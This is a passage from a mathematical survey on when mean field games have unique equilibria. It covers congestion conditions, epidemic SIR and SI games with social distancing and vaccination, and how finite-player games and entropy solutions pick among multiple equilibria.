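Severe congestion violates the condition. For example, when α = 3 and k is negligible, players move at speed 1 where the density and slope are both 1, but at only 0.75 where the density is 1.2 and the slope is 1.3, even though the steeper slope means they have more to gain from moving. The flow of people, which is density times speed, is 1 in the first place and 0.90 in the second. Because the flow is smaller where the slope is steeper, the expression that the uniqueness proof needs to be non-negative is about −0.027. For α = 1, the flow would rise from 1 to 1.3, and the expression would be about 0.049.

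The condition also fails when crowds make movement easier, because ∂ₘH is then positive. It fails again when the population carries players along at a velocity v(m) that they do not choose, because the Hamiltonian then contains the term −v(m)·p, whose derivative in m changes sign with p. For example, if a denser crowd pushes players further to the right, crowding helps those who want to go right and harms those who want to go left. No choice of effort cost avoids this, since the matrix must be positive semidefinite for every p.

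In *Existence and uniqueness result for mean field games with congestion effect*, Guéant (2011) extends the condition to finitely many states, where players move along the links of a graph and the cost of a jump can depend on the whole distribution. His existence theorem allows almost any form of congestion. His uniqueness theorem requires that payoffs be strictly monotone and that a larger matrix be positive semidefinite for all value differences. If the cost of leaving a node is ½a²mᵅ, where m is the share of players at that node, the matrix condition again becomes α ≤ 2.

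However, the matrix condition fails if the cost of jumping depends only on crowding at the destination. A fuller destination makes jumping more expensive for players elsewhere but not for those already there, so being in the crowded node becomes relatively more attractive, the opposite of crowd aversion.

Guéant's condition also excludes the jump rates a + b(x, m) unless b is independent of the population, because the term b(x, m)Δu changes sign with Δu, just as v(m)·p does with p. Cecchin and colleagues can allow such rates because they need an inequality only for the value differences that occur in equilibrium, and they let the crowd cost compensate for the worst of these. Displacement monotonicity, which Gangbo and colleagues extended to non-separable Hamiltonians, instead relies on convexity in the player's position, so it has no direct counterpart for jumps between unordered states.

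## Why the standard conditions do not fit epidemic games

In an epidemic, a person's risk of infection depends on how many others are infected, and that number depends on everyone's earlier behaviour. The population therefore affects each person's dynamics, even if it has no direct effect on their costs. Elie, Hubert and Turinici study one of the simplest games of this kind in *Contact rate epidemic control of COVID-19* (2020).

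### The model

Let S(t), I(t) and R(t) be the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered. Recovered people stay immune. The shares follow the SIR equations

S′ = −β̄SI, I′ = β̄SI − γI, R′ = γI,

where γ is the recovery rate and β̄(t) is the average contact rate, scaled to include how easily the disease spreads.

A susceptible person chooses her own contact rate β(t) between a minimum β_min > 0 and the normal rate β₀. She becomes infected at the rate β(t)I(t), so her probability of infection by time t is

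1 − exp( −∫₀ᵗ βI ds ).

Until she is infected, she pays c(β) per day for keeping her contacts below normal. Infection costs her a single amount r, after which she has no more decisions to make. Her expected cost is

∫₀ᵀ ( c(β) + rβI ) exp( −∫₀ᵗ βI ds ) dt,

where the exponential is the probability that she is still susceptible. In equilibrium, the contact rate that minimises this cost equals the average rate β̄ that produces the epidemic.

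Let u(t) be the lowest expected cost from time t onward for someone who is still susceptible. It satisfies

−u′ = min over β of { c(β) + βI(r − u) }, with u(T) = 0.

The difference r − u is what she would lose by becoming infected immediately, since she would incur r but avoid the costs she still expects. It is always positive because she might escape infection even without any effort.

Elie and colleagues assume that c is decreasing and strictly convex. The expression in braces then has exactly one minimiser at each moment, so every epidemic has a unique best response. They also show that the best contact rate can change only at a limited speed, so the responses lie in a compact set and Schauder's theorem gives an equilibrium. They leave uniqueness open. They list monotonicity among the known methods and remark that none seems to apply directly.

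### The same equilibrium from every starting guess

In their numerical example, Elie and colleagues use the effort cost c(β) = β₀/β − 1, with β₀ = 0.2, β_min = 0.05 and γ = 0.1 per day. The basic reproduction number is therefore 2, meaning that one infected person infects two others on average when almost everyone is susceptible and nobody takes precautions. At the start, 1% of the population is infected and nobody has recovered. The cost of infection is r = 300, and the game lasts 360 days.

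With this effort cost, the best contact rate is

β = √( β₀ / ((r − u)I) ),

as long as it lies between β_min and β₀. A person starts to reduce her contacts when (r − u)I exceeds 1/β₀ = 5.

In the computed equilibrium, people behave normally at first, cut their contacts sharply as infections rise, and slowly return to normal after the peak. Compared with nobody cutting contacts, the probability of infection falls from 80% to 62%, and the expected cost falls by about 12% to 211.33. A planner who chose one contact rate path for everybody could lower the expected cost to 200.25 by starting restrictions later and keeping them for 151 days instead of 96.

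The algorithm starts with a guess for the contact rate path and computes the resulting epidemic. It then adjusts the path slightly in the direction that would lower one person's cost if the epidemic stayed the same, and repeats. Every starting guess that Elie and colleagues tried led to the same equilibrium.

This is evidence for uniqueness, but a procedure like this can find only the equilibria it converges to. In the earlier herding game, for example, simple iteration from any guess above one half leads to the same outer equilibrium, although two others exist. The experiments also cover only particular parameter values.

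Two later papers also leave uniqueness unproved. Buckley and Vladimirsky (2025), in *Behavioral patterns and mean-field games in epidemiological models*, add waning immunity, deaths, and people who ignore the epidemic or copy others. Their extensive experiments always appear to give a single equilibrium, but they note that there is no proof. Aurell, Carmona and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal incentives to mitigate epidemics*, study a regulator who sets recommended contact levels and payments. They assume uniqueness by allowing only policies that lead to exactly one equilibrium.

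### Lasry–Lions monotonicity holds but its proof fails

There is no discounting, so counting the infection cost at time T instead of on the day of infection doesn't change anyone's total cost. The terminal cost is then 0 for susceptible people and r for everyone else, and the running cost is c(β). Neither depends on the population, so both Lasry–Lions sums are zero and the condition holds.

In Φ, the quantity that the proof follows, the infected and recovered states drop out because their value is r in both equilibria. What remains is

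Φ = (u₁ − u₂)(S₁ − S₂).

To isolate the effect of infection, suppose first that the contact rate is the same number β in both epidemics. Write D for r − u. Then u′ = −c(β) − βID and S′ = −βIS, and the product rule gives

Φ′ = −β( I₁D₁ − I₂D₂ )( S₁ − S₂ ) − β( D₂ − D₁ )( I₁S₁ − I₂S₂ ).

Four of the eight products cancel, which leaves

Φ′ = β( I₁ − I₂ )( D₁S₂ − D₂S₁ ).

This is the SIR version of the leftover term in the general finite-state calculation, and it can be positive or negative. Let β = 0.2 and D₁ = D₂ = 100, with 10% of people infected in epidemic 1 and 5% in epidemic 2. The term is 0.1 if 60% of people are susceptible in epidemic 1 and 70% in epidemic 2, and −0.1 if the susceptible shares are swapped.

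Both signs can occur at different times for the same pair of epidemics. An epidemic that spreads faster at first has more infected people and fewer susceptible people than a slower one. Later, when the faster one has mostly burned out and the slower one is still growing, the faster one has fewer infected people and fewer susceptible people.

If the contact rate really were fixed, two epidemics with the same start would be identical. When people choose their contact rates, the full identity is

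Φ′ = −( S₂B₁ + S₁B₂ ) + ( I₁ − I₂ )( β₂D₁S₂ − β₁D₂S₁ ),

where B₁ is the rate at which a person in epidemic 1 would lose by using the contact rate β₂, and B₂ is the corresponding loss in epidemic 2. Neither loss can be negative, so the first term helps the proof. However, it isn't always large enough. If D₁ = D₂ at some moment, the whole right-hand side equals

−( h₁ − h₂ )( S₁ − S₂ ),

where h is the minimum of c(β) + βID over β. Since h rises with I, Φ increases whenever the epidemic with more infected people has fewer susceptible ones. The proof needs Φ never to increase.

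Making costs depend on the number of infected people can even destroy the monotonicity. Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), in *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, consider a version of their model in which susceptible and infected people pay an "awareness" cost that rises with the infected share, while recovered people pay nothing. Suppose this cost is kI for both groups, with k > 0. If one population has 10 percentage points more infected people, 10 more recovered and 20 fewer susceptible than another, the Lasry–Lions sum is

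k(0.1)(−0.2) + k(0.1)(0.1) = −0.01k,

which violates the condition.

### The finite-state theorem of 2026

Cecchin and colleagues control the leftover term by requiring running costs to be monotone with a sufficiently large margin C_f. In Elie and colleagues' game, the running costs do not depend on the population, so C_f = 0 and assumption (A4) fails.

The infection rate also violates (A3), which limits how fast jump rates may change with the population. For susceptible people, with β held fixed, it would require

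β|I₁ − I₂| ≤ L_b·N·( I₁R₁ + I₂R₂ ),

where N is the sum of the absolute differences between the two populations' shares. If nobody has recovered, the right-hand side is zero. But the infection rate is still higher when 2% of people are infected than when 1% are, so no constant L_b works. The simulations of Elie and colleagues start with no recovered people.

Excluding that boundary would not help much. Suppose 1% of people have recovered in both populations, while 1% are infected in one and 2% in the other. For β = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.002 and the right-hand side is 0.000006·L_b, so L_b must be at least about 333. With three states, (A4) would then require a margin C_f of more than 6 million.

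The proof by Cecchin and colleagues also uses the effort that players would make to reverse a bad jump. An infected person can't become susceptible again through effort, so the effort term doesn't contain the information required for the proof.

### Displacement monotonicity

Displacement monotonicity requires positions with distances between them, but the states susceptible, infected and recovered are only labels. Nobody can be halfway between susceptible and infected, so the condition has no direct meaning in epidemic games.

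One can create a continuous state by replacing a person's health with her probability p of still being susceptible. If p falls at the rate v, then v = βIp, and her expected running cost is

p·c( v/(Ip) ) + rv.

This is jointly convex in p and v, the player's own variables, as displacement arguments require. The difficulty is how the cost depends on the population.

To see this, suppose nobody recovers and everyone starts with the same p and follows the same strategy. Compare two populations in which susceptible people become infected at the same rate λ = v/p. The expression in the displacement condition then simplifies to

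( c(λ/I₁) − c(λ/I₂) )( p₁ − p₂ ).

If p₁ > p₂, more people are susceptible in population 1, so fewer are infected. Its members can have more contacts at the same risk λ, which lowers their effort cost. The first factor is therefore negative and the second positive, so the condition fails.

### Contraction and the length of an epidemic

Roy, Singh and Narahari (2023), in *Recent Advances in Modeling and Control of Epidemics*, suggest contraction arguments as a way to prove uniqueness in epidemic games, but these arguments can be limited to very short time horizons.

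We can estimate the time limit directly with the parameters of Elie and colleagues. If the others' contact rate changes by at most η on every day, the logarithm of I changes by at most about ηt by day t. The best contact rate is proportional to 1/√I, so it changes by at most about ½β₀ηt = 0.1ηt, which is less than η for the first 10 days. Smaller effects through S and u reduce the limit to about nine days, but the simulated game lasts 360 days.

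Behaviour hardly matters in such a short game. Reducing contacts is worthwhile only if (r − u)I > 5. Since r = 300, this requires more than 1.67% of people to be infected. Starting from 1%, the epidemic takes about five days to reach that level even if nobody takes precautions. A game shorter than that has only one equilibrium because nobody reduces contacts, whatever they expect.

General estimates become much worse as the horizon grows. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of almost β₀ − γ = 0.1 per day. An estimate that allowed differences to grow at this rate throughout would contain a factor of e³⁶, more than 10¹⁵, after 360 days. Growth stops when enough people are immune, but a bound based only on the largest possible growth rate doesn't account for this.

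Vaccination adds another obstacle. In the main model of Liu and Dayanıklı, people choose their social contacts and their vaccination rate, and vaccination costs are linear. The best strategy is to vaccinate at the maximum rate until a switching time and then stop. The usual contraction argument does not apply directly because the vaccination rate jumps at the switching time.

Liu and Dayanıklı therefore fix the switching times first. For a sufficiently short horizon, the remaining equations then have exactly one solution. Assuming that vaccination costs less than infection, they use Brouwer's theorem to find switching times that are consistent with people's choices. This proves that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique, even for a short horizon, because more than one set of switching times could be consistent with those choices.

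Buckley and Vladimirsky suggest that a contraction argument might prove uniqueness in their model. The argument would need estimates that grow less quickly with the time horizon to cover a whole epidemic.

### Caution now and risk later

If other people reduce their contacts today, fewer of them will be infected soon. A susceptible person then faces less risk, so she can reasonably have more contacts. But the others' caution also leaves more people susceptible, so the disease can spread further when they return to normal behaviour. She may then face more risk than if they had never been careful.

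Cho (2020), in *Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing*, finds this pattern in a similar game. Compared with an epidemic in which nobody adapts, the equilibrium has a lower peak and a longer tail, because more susceptible people remain after the peak.

A calculation with the parameters of Elie and colleagues shows the effect on one person's best response. It compares two epidemics, neither of which is an equilibrium. In the first, everyone else keeps the normal contact rate of 0.2 throughout. In the second, they halve it to 0.1 for the first 30 days and then return to 0.2. The table gives the approximate share of people infected and the best contact rate for someone who is still susceptible.

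| Day | Infected, no caution | Best contact rate | Infected, early caution | Best contact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 16% | 0.09 | 3.5% | 0.20 |
| 60 | 11% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.14 |
| 75 | 6% | 0.12 | 14% | 0.10 |

Because the others are cautious early on, she can behave normally on day 45 but is more careful on day 75 than she would otherwise have been. The best-response map is therefore neither increasing nor decreasing in the others' caution.

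On day 60, the infected shares are almost equal, but her best contact rates differ. If people were cautious early, much of the epidemic still lies ahead, and she may well catch the disease later even if she avoids it now. Her expected future cost u is therefore higher, so avoiding infection that day is worth less to her (r − u is only about 110, compared with about 200 in the other epidemic). Higher expected future risk can thus make people less careful now, while a high current infection level makes them more careful.

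In some models, others' caution can increase a person's risk immediately. Buckley and Vladimirsky assume that people meet members of each group in proportion to the number of contacts that group makes. If susceptible people cut their contacts, a larger share of the remaining contacts is with infected people. Suppose 70% of people are susceptible, 20% are infected and make 3 contacts a day, and 10% are recovered and make 5. With the baseline transmission probability in their model, a susceptible person's infection risk per contact is about 2.0% when susceptible people make 5 contacts a day and 3.6% when they make only 2. The higher risk gives each of them a reason to cut back further.

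Economists call actions strategic substitutes if one person's action becomes less attractive when others do more of it, and strategic complements if it becomes more attractive. In *Nash SIR* (2020), where social activity also has economic benefits, decisions to avoid contact can shift between the two during an epidemic.

One could try to adapt Light and Weintraub's argument for stationary games if people always became less cautious as others became more cautious. In an epidemic, this response can reverse between one date and another, so their comparison of two equilibria fails. Graber and Mészáros's summary condition allows some reversals because it adds up the changes over the whole game, but checking it would require a bound on the total response to every possible change in the infection path. *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics* (Olson and Reluga, 2026)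 still describes uniqueness in epidemic games as unresolved in general, and proves it for one model by solving that model explicitly.

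## Epidemic games with one equilibrium and with several

In the game that Olson and Reluga solve, infected people never recover and stay infectious, so the population consists of an infected share I(t) and a susceptible share 1 − I(t). The epidemic ends at a known date T, when mass vaccination or some other measure removes all further risk. Becoming infected lowers a person's payoff by 1, there is no discounting, and the unit of time is such that I′ = I(1 − I) when nobody takes precautions.

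A susceptible person can spend c per unit of time on social distancing, which lowers her infection rate from I to (1 − kc)I. Here k is the efficiency of distancing, and spending 1/k prevents infection completely. She knows when she becomes infected and stops spending then.

As in the SIR game of Elie and colleagues, let u(t) be a susceptible person's lowest expected cost from time t onward. Here it satisfies

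−u′ = min over c of { c + (1 − kc)I(1 − u) }, with u(T) = 0.

The expression in braces is linear in c up to the threshold 1/k. She chooses c = 0 if kI(1 − u) is below 1, and c = 1/k if it is above 1.

### Waiting, then distancing fully

The infected share I never falls, and u falls steadily because less time remains in which costs can arise. So I(1 − u) rises throughout the game, whatever other people do, and can pass 1/k only once. Every best response is therefore to wait and then distance fully until the end.

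Each course of the epidemic has only one best response, so in equilibrium everyone switches at the same moment. Suppose they distance for the last x units of time. Infections then stop, and anyone still susceptible at the switch pays x/k for certain. Setting u = x/k in the switching condition kI(1 − u) = 1 gives

I(T − x) = 1/(k − x).

The epidemic is at a lower level when the switch comes earlier, so the left-hand side falls as x grows, while the right-hand side rises. The two sides can therefore be equal for at most one x. If I(T) is below 1/k, nobody ever distances, and if T < k and I(0) is above 1/(k − T), everyone distances from the start.

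Olson and Reluga illustrate the game with T = 6, k = 6 and 2% of people infected at the start. The solution is x ≈ 2.87, so people behave normally until about time 3.13, when 32% are infected. Without distancing, 89% would be infected by the end. Distancing lowers the expected cost for someone initially susceptible from 0.89 to 0.64.

At time 2.28, when one person in six is infected, the immediate risk of infection already matches the burden of distancing. People wait a little longer to start distancing because, if they avoided infection at that point, they would still face the burden of distancing until the end.

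The best response to other people's behaviour gives the same result. If others distance for less than 2.87 units, it is best to distance for 2.87. If they distance for 3 units, the best response is 2.56; for 3.5 units it is 0.98, and for 4 units it is zero. The best response never rises as others distance for longer, so it equals their distancing time at only one value, as in the congestion game at the beginning.

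Among strategies of this form, the equilibrium also minimises the average cost, which is unusual for an epidemic game. If others switch slightly earlier, they reduce infections only from that moment on, and by then a person who follows the equilibrium is about to be fully protected. Olson and Reluga note that this agrees with a result in Frederick Chen's 2012 discrete-time game of public avoidance.

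### The proof for all time-dependent strategies

Olson and Reluga first study strategies with one switch. They then allow any piecewise continuous spending path and use Pontryagin's maximum principle, which gives conditions that every optimal path must satisfy. These conditions lead to the equation for u above, together with the equation for I. The unknown is again the starting value u(0).

For each guess of u(0), they run both equations forward and record when u reaches zero. While people wait, I(1 − u) grows in proportion to eᵗ, so the guess determines the time τ of the switch. For games with a switch, the total length is

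T = τ + k − 1/I(τ).

The length of the game increases with τ, and τ increases with u(0), so each length corresponds to exactly one guess for u(0) and there is exactly one equilibrium. In the example, a guess of 0.5 fits a game of length 4.87, and a guess of 0.8 fits one of length 7.55. Only u(0) ≈ 0.637 fits T = 6.

The argument depends on infections never declining. If infected people can recover, the risk eventually falls and people may stop distancing before the end. Discounting can also make u rise for a while, although Olson and Reluga report that their result still holds in that case, based on work they had not yet published.

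The threshold-linear effect of spending keeps spending constant on each side of the switch, so one can integrate the equations exactly. If distancing has smoothly diminishing returns, spending changes continuously and this integration no longer works. Olson and Reluga propose to approximate such games by piecewise-linear ones and take a limit. Taking the limit needs care, because games with one equilibrium each can converge to a game with many. This happens in the game with terminal cost −M·x as its horizon rises to 2c₀.

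They also expect uniqueness when distancing cannot prevent infection completely, but have not proved it. They warn in an appendix that small changes to the one-switch game can make both existence and uniqueness fail, but give no example.

### SIR games without an end date

For the SIR game with an infinite horizon, Olson and Reluga describe two earlier attempts to prove uniqueness. Reluga made a serious attempt in 2013, using a piecewise linear cost of distancing, but did not give a complete formal proof, and the method is hard to extend to even slightly more complicated games. In 2025 Schnyder, Molina, Yamamoto and Turner proved uniqueness by showing that equilibrium behaviour depends only on the current number of infected people and the final number of susceptible people. This also gave them formulas for the course of the epidemic.

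A short calculation shows how such a reduction can arise. Suppose people pay c(β) for a contact rate β whether or not they have been infected, perhaps because they cannot tell. Infection costs r, and a person who is susceptible at the start escapes it with probability

p = exp( −∫ βI dt ).

A slightly higher contact rate at time t lowers p in proportion to I(t)p. At an interior optimum she balances this against the cost of having fewer contacts:

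−c′(β(t)) = r·I(t)·p.

If everyone behaves the same way, p is the final susceptible share divided by the initial one. The contact rate at each moment then depends only on current infections and the final susceptible share, so finding an equilibrium means finding one number.

This does not settle uniqueness by itself. If people expect more of the population to escape infection, each person has more reason to be careful, because a later infection is less likely to waste the effort. More people then do escape. Since the share that escapes rises with the share expected to escape, one still has to show that the two are equal at only one value.

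Olson and Reluga object that the cost assumptions of Schnyder and colleagues, about both convexity and information, are mathematically convenient but debatable. They argue that a model should count costs as people actually incur them. In their own model, for example, people no longer incur prevention costs once they know they are infected.

*Nash SIR* states that an SIR model by Farboodi, Jarosch and Shimer also has a unique equilibrium path. Olson and Reluga cite that model but list a general proof of uniqueness for SIR games as an open problem.

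### Vaccination

Uniqueness is easier to prove when people choose only whether to vaccinate. Suppose they decide once, before the epidemic, and the vaccine is fully effective. The infection risk π for unvaccinated people then falls as more people vaccinate. In equilibrium, unless everyone makes the same choice, π equals the cost of vaccination divided by the cost of infection. Since π is falling, it can equal this ratio at only one vaccination level.

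For an SIR epidemic that begins with very few infections, the risk satisfies

π = 1 − exp( −R₀(1 − v)π ),

where v is the vaccinated share and R₀ is the basic reproduction number. If R₀ = 2 and vaccination costs half as much as infection, the equilibrium has π = ½ and v ≈ 31%. Vaccinating 50% would prevent the epidemic, but nobody would then have a reason to pay for the vaccine. Liu and Dayanıklı describe earlier work on a stationary vaccination game in which people choose a probability of vaccinating, and cite a separate paper on uniqueness in such games.

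Liu and Dayanıklı report that Doncel, Gast and Gaujal studied a game in which susceptible people choose a vaccination rate during an epidemic. In equilibrium, they vaccinate at the maximum rate until some date and then stop, earlier than a planner would want.

With fixed contact rates and linear vaccination costs, this structure gives a short proof of uniqueness. Suppose there were two equilibria, with stopping dates t₁ < t₂. The epidemics are identical until t₁. After that, vaccination continues only in the second equilibrium, so a person who declines the vaccine there is less likely to have caught the disease by any later date. If each day of illness before T costs the same, a later infection also costs no more than an earlier one. Her expected cost of staying unvaccinated at t₁ is therefore no higher than in the first equilibrium, where people had stopped because the vaccine was no longer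 worth its cost. She would also stop by t₁, so t₂ cannot be an equilibrium stopping date.

The proof compares epidemics that differ only in how long vaccination lasts. The comparison fails when people also choose their contacts, as in Liu and Dayanıklı's game, because lower infection levels can lead them to have more contact.

### Short horizons and government policy

A government that sets rules for an epidemic needs to know how people will respond. The government and the population are playing a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and the others respond. If a policy leads to several equilibria, the leader's objective is not well defined without a further assumption about which one occurs.

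Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), in *Epidemic Control using Stackelberg Mean Field Game with Budget Constraint*, study a government that chooses social distancing guidelines and a vaccination rate. It may overspend its budget but pays a penalty for any deficit at the end. People choose only how much to socialise, and immunity wanes. A contraction argument shows that each policy leads to exactly one population equilibrium if the time horizon is short enough.

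The contraction argument works here because the government chooses the vaccination rate, which avoids the abrupt stop in Liu and Dayanıklı's other game. The policies must also have a common upper bound, so that one horizon is short enough for all of them. The theorem gives no explicit limit on the length of that horizon. Liu and Dayanıklı remark that much of the literature on Stackelberg games assumes a unique response.

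### Identical people who behave differently

Most of these models are solved only for equilibria in which people in the same health state act alike. *Dynamic Games of Social Distancing during an Epidemic* (Kordonis, Lagos and Papavassilopoulos, 2021) drops this restriction. In its game, people don't know their own infection state. Each week they choose how much to go out, between a necessary minimum and a maximum set by the government. They enjoy going out, and enjoy it more when others do too.

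Kordonis and colleagues prove that every best strategy uses only the minimum and maximum levels of precaution, because precautions reinforce each other over time. Suppose a person is certain to escape infection in a careful week and has a 40% chance of escaping it in a careless one. Over two weeks, the chance of escape is 16% with no careful week, 40% with one and 100% with two, so the first careful week adds 24 percentage points and the second adds 60. If a careful week is 0.42 times as bad as infection, being careful in both weeks is as good as being careful in neither, and either is better than being careful in only one.

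When two strategies tie in this way, identical people can split between them, and the level of infection adjusts until the tie holds. Kordonis and colleagues find that with N decision weeks, identical people use at most N + 1 different strategies. They can also rank these strategies so that each is at least as careful in every week as those ranked below it.

The numerical example covers 13 weeks, with a basic reproduction number of 2.4 and 1% of people infected at the start. For some levels of vulnerability, identical people follow clearly different strategies. Toward the end, those who were less careful can even be less likely to be infectious, because many of them have already caught the disease and recovered.

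This asymmetry does not prove that there are several equilibria. If two identical people exchange strategies, the population flow stays the same, so the two arrangements count as one equilibrium when equilibria are counted by flow. Kordonis and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists, but the split between strategies does not show whether there is another equilibrium with a different flow.

### Two equilibria when infection goes unnoticed

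The same lack of information can produce different epidemics. An example is the SI game with 2% infected at the start and T = 8, modified so that precautions only halve a person's risk, at a cost of 0.02 per unit of time. People do not learn whether they are infected until the game ends, so they may keep taking precautions after they are infected and no longer need them.

In one equilibrium nobody takes precautions, and 98% of people are infected by the end. Someone who was initially susceptible has a 1.7% chance of escaping infection. If she alone took precautions from time 3.5 onward, she would raise this chance to 10%. That gain is worth 0.084 to her, which is less than the 0.09 she loses by taking precautions. No other starting time makes them worthwhile either.

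In a second equilibrium, everyone takes precautions from about time 2.41 until the end, by which point 79% have been infected. Someone initially susceptible has a 22% chance of escaping infection, compared with 5.6% if she alone took no precautions. This lowers her expected cost of infection by 0.16, which is more than the 0.11 expected cost of the precautions. Her expected total cost is about 0.90, compared with 0.98 in the first equilibrium, so everyone would prefer the second.

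The multiple equilibria come from the factor p in the earlier formula for the best contact rate. A person's precautions are likely to be wasted when others are careless, because she has probably been infected already or soon will be. They are worth more when others are careful, since she then has a better chance of staying healthy until the end.

If people knew their infection status, the careless equilibrium would disappear. Near the end, when almost everyone else is infected, someone who knew she was still healthy would gladly give up 0.02 per unit of time to halve her risk.

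### When activity depends on other people's activity

In *Nash SIR*, the economist David McAdams considers another possible source of multiple equilibria. Going out is worth more when others go out, because there are more people to meet. Infected people may have no symptoms, so everyone who has not yet been sick decides how much to distance without knowing whether they have been infected.

Let y be the fraction of their normal contacts that these people keep. The gain from a little more distancing, minus its cost, is proportional to

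y(B − a₂N) − (a₁ + a₂R).

Here N is the share of people who have not been sick, and R is the share who have recovered from sickness. The constant a₁ measures the value of being in public, and a₂ measures the value of meeting others there. B is the expected harm that full distancing would prevent if nobody else distanced.

If B is at most a₂N, the expression is negative for every y, so nobody distances whatever the others do. Otherwise it rises with y, so distancing becomes less worthwhile as others distance more. In both cases there is only one symmetric outcome at that date. Distancing can encourage more distancing only in the first case, where it is never worthwhile for anyone to start.

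This argument takes the state of the epidemic and the harm from infection as given. Both depend on behaviour at other dates, so McAdams concludes that the whole epidemic may still have several equilibrium paths. At most one equilibrium path ends in each possible final state. His algorithm follows the equations backward from each candidate final state and keeps the candidates that lead back to the actual starting state. The paper contains no worked example with two equilibrium paths and does not settle whether identical people could behave differently in equilibrium.

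Another source of multiplicity appears in the model of Buckley and Vladimirsky, where the risk per contact rises when other susceptible people stay home.

Their utility function gives each susceptible person one best contact rate for every rate that the others choose, but several rates can still be best responses to themselves. Suppose 2% of people are infected, 98% are susceptible, and becoming infected would lower a person's expected future utility by 43 units. With the other parameters at their baseline values, three rates are best responses to themselves, at about 0.11, 0.55 and 1.8 contacts per day. Each contact carries a 5.5% risk of infection if everyone else makes 0.11 contacts per day, but only a 0.5% risk if they make 1.8.

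An infection in this model directly causes a loss of about 4.5 units a day for ten days, which is close to 43. A susceptible person would face a loss of 43 only if they otherwise expected to stay healthy, so Buckley and Vladimirsky's simulations may never reach it. If an epidemic did reach it, the epidemic could continue in different ways, depending on which contact rate people expected.

### How applied models find an equilibrium

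Applied papers usually compute one solution of the equations and then study how it changes with the parameters. Buckley and Vladimirsky treat the equations as a boundary value problem that fixes the initial state of the epidemic and the value functions at the final time. Their solver starts from the best response of one person in a population that behaves normally throughout.

In the SI example with unnoticed infections, a search from this starting guess would miss the careful equilibrium. The best response to a careless population is to be careless, so the search would stop at the careless equilibrium. Numerical tests of uniqueness should therefore use very different starting guesses.

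Kordonis and colleagues search for equilibria from many starting points. Because the strategies can be ranked, they need to find only the share of people who go out as much as possible in each week. For 13 weeks and one type of player, this reduces the search from 8,192 possible strategies to 13 numbers. They minimise a quantity that is zero at equilibria and nowhere else, so they can check whether each result is an equilibrium, but not whether they have found them all.

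More realistic information makes the computation larger. Doebeli and Vladimirsky (2026), in *Partial health status observability and time horizon uncertainty*, study people who can lose their immunity without noticing. Each person's contact rate depends on her estimated probability p of still being immune. While she stays healthy, this estimate changes according to

p′ = −γp + λp(1 − p),

where γ is the rate at which immunity disappears and λ is the infection rate she would face if susceptible. The second term is positive because staying healthy despite exposure is evidence of immunity. More contacts therefore increase both her risk and what she learns from staying healthy.

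The population now includes people with every possible value of p, which leads to partial differential equations. Doebeli and Vladimirsky approximate them by a larger system of ordinary differential equations and again solve a boundary value problem. They can also account for an uncertain end date by adding conditions at each date when the epidemic might end.

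## Which equilibrium survives in large finite games and under common noise

Every mean field equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the game with a large but finite number of players, N, so this property does not help to choose between several mean field equilibria. The exact equilibria of the N-player games can help, because some mean field equilibria are not limits of them as N grows.

### Following the majority between two states

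*On non-unique solutions in mean field games* (Hajek and Livesay, 2019) studies a game with two states, 0 and 1. A player's running cost is the share of the other players in the opposite state, plus ½α² if she chooses to jump at rate α. She also jumps involuntarily at rate η. There is no terminal cost.

Let x be the share of players in state 0 minus the share in state 1, and let y be the extra expected cost of being in state 1. The mean field equations are then

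x′ = y − x|y| − 2ηx and −y′ = x − ½y|y| − 2ηy, with x(0) given and y(T) = 0.

If half the players start in each state, x = y = 0 is always an equilibrium. For small x and y, the equations reduce to x″ = −(1 − 4η²)x, which has the same form as in Cirant's attraction game. For η < ½ the imbalance can oscillate, and other equilibria appear once the horizon exceeds

T_c = ( π − arccos(2η) ) / √(1 − 4η²).

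For η = 0 this is π/2, and another pair of equilibria appears each time T grows by π. At T = 10 there are seven equilibria: the balanced one and three mirror-image pairs. The majority never changes sides in one pair, changes sides once in another, and twice in the third.

Hajek and Livesay, unlike Cirant, can count the equilibria exactly, because x² + y² − 4ηxy − xy|y| stays constant along every solution. Each solution therefore follows a fixed curve, and larger loops take longer to complete.

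Erhan Bayraktar and Xin Zhang extend the analysis to uneven starts in *On non-uniqueness in mean field games*. For η ≥ ½, the equilibrium is unique at every horizon because involuntary jumps break up a majority faster than players want to rebuild it. For η < ½, it is still unique if the initial imbalance is at least 1 − η² − η√(2 + η²), which is also the imbalance that players can sustain indefinitely. With η = 0.25, this threshold is reached when about 79% of players start in the same state. From any smaller imbalance, the number of equilibria grows without limit as the horizon gets longer.

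### One equilibrium for each finite number of players

In the game with N + 1 players, a player can see how many of the others are in state 0 and let her jump rate depend on this number. Her value function then has 2(N + 1) components, one for each combination of her own state and that number. Their values at time T are known, and solving the equations backward from T gives exactly one solution. The finite game therefore has exactly one equilibrium in such strategies.

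The mean field game can have several equilibria because players respond only to the path they expect the population to take, and more than one path can come about if everyone expects it. Players in the finite game instead decide what to do for every possible composition of the population, so they don't need to guess its path.

Hajek and Livesay prove that, for η > 0, if the population's path converges to a deterministic path as N grows, the limit is a mean field equilibrium. They conjecture that these limits are exactly the stable fixed points of the best-response map. A fixed point is stable if repeated best responses lead back to it after a small disturbance.

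A calculation for η = 0 supports the conjecture. If players expect a small imbalance proportional to sin(πt/(2T)), their best response produces the same imbalance multiplied by (2T/π)². The balanced equilibrium is therefore unstable for T > π/2, exactly when other equilibria exist. In simulations with 400 players, half of them starting in each state, the population moved to one side and stayed there. Equilibria in which the majority changes sides did not appear.

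### Entropy solutions

Bayraktar and Zhang describe the limit through a single equation. Let Y(s, x) be the extra cost of being in state 1 when a time s remains and the imbalance is x. It satisfies

∂ₛY + ∂ₓ( 2ηxY + ½xY|Y| − ½Y² − ½x² ) = 0, with Y(0, x) = 0.

An equation of this form is a conservation law: the total of Y over an interval changes only through what flows across the ends.

Each equilibrium path traces a curve in the plane of s and x, and one can calculate Y along it. For η < ½ and large s, these curves cross, so the same point has several candidate values of Y, one for each equilibrium. A single-valued solution requires cutting the curves off along a shock, a line where Y jumps. The conservation law determines the shock's speed but still allows more than one solution.

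The entropy solution is the one in which curves run into shocks as s increases and never start from them. It is also the limit we get by adding a little diffusion to the equation, which smooths out the jumps, and then letting the diffusion tend to zero.

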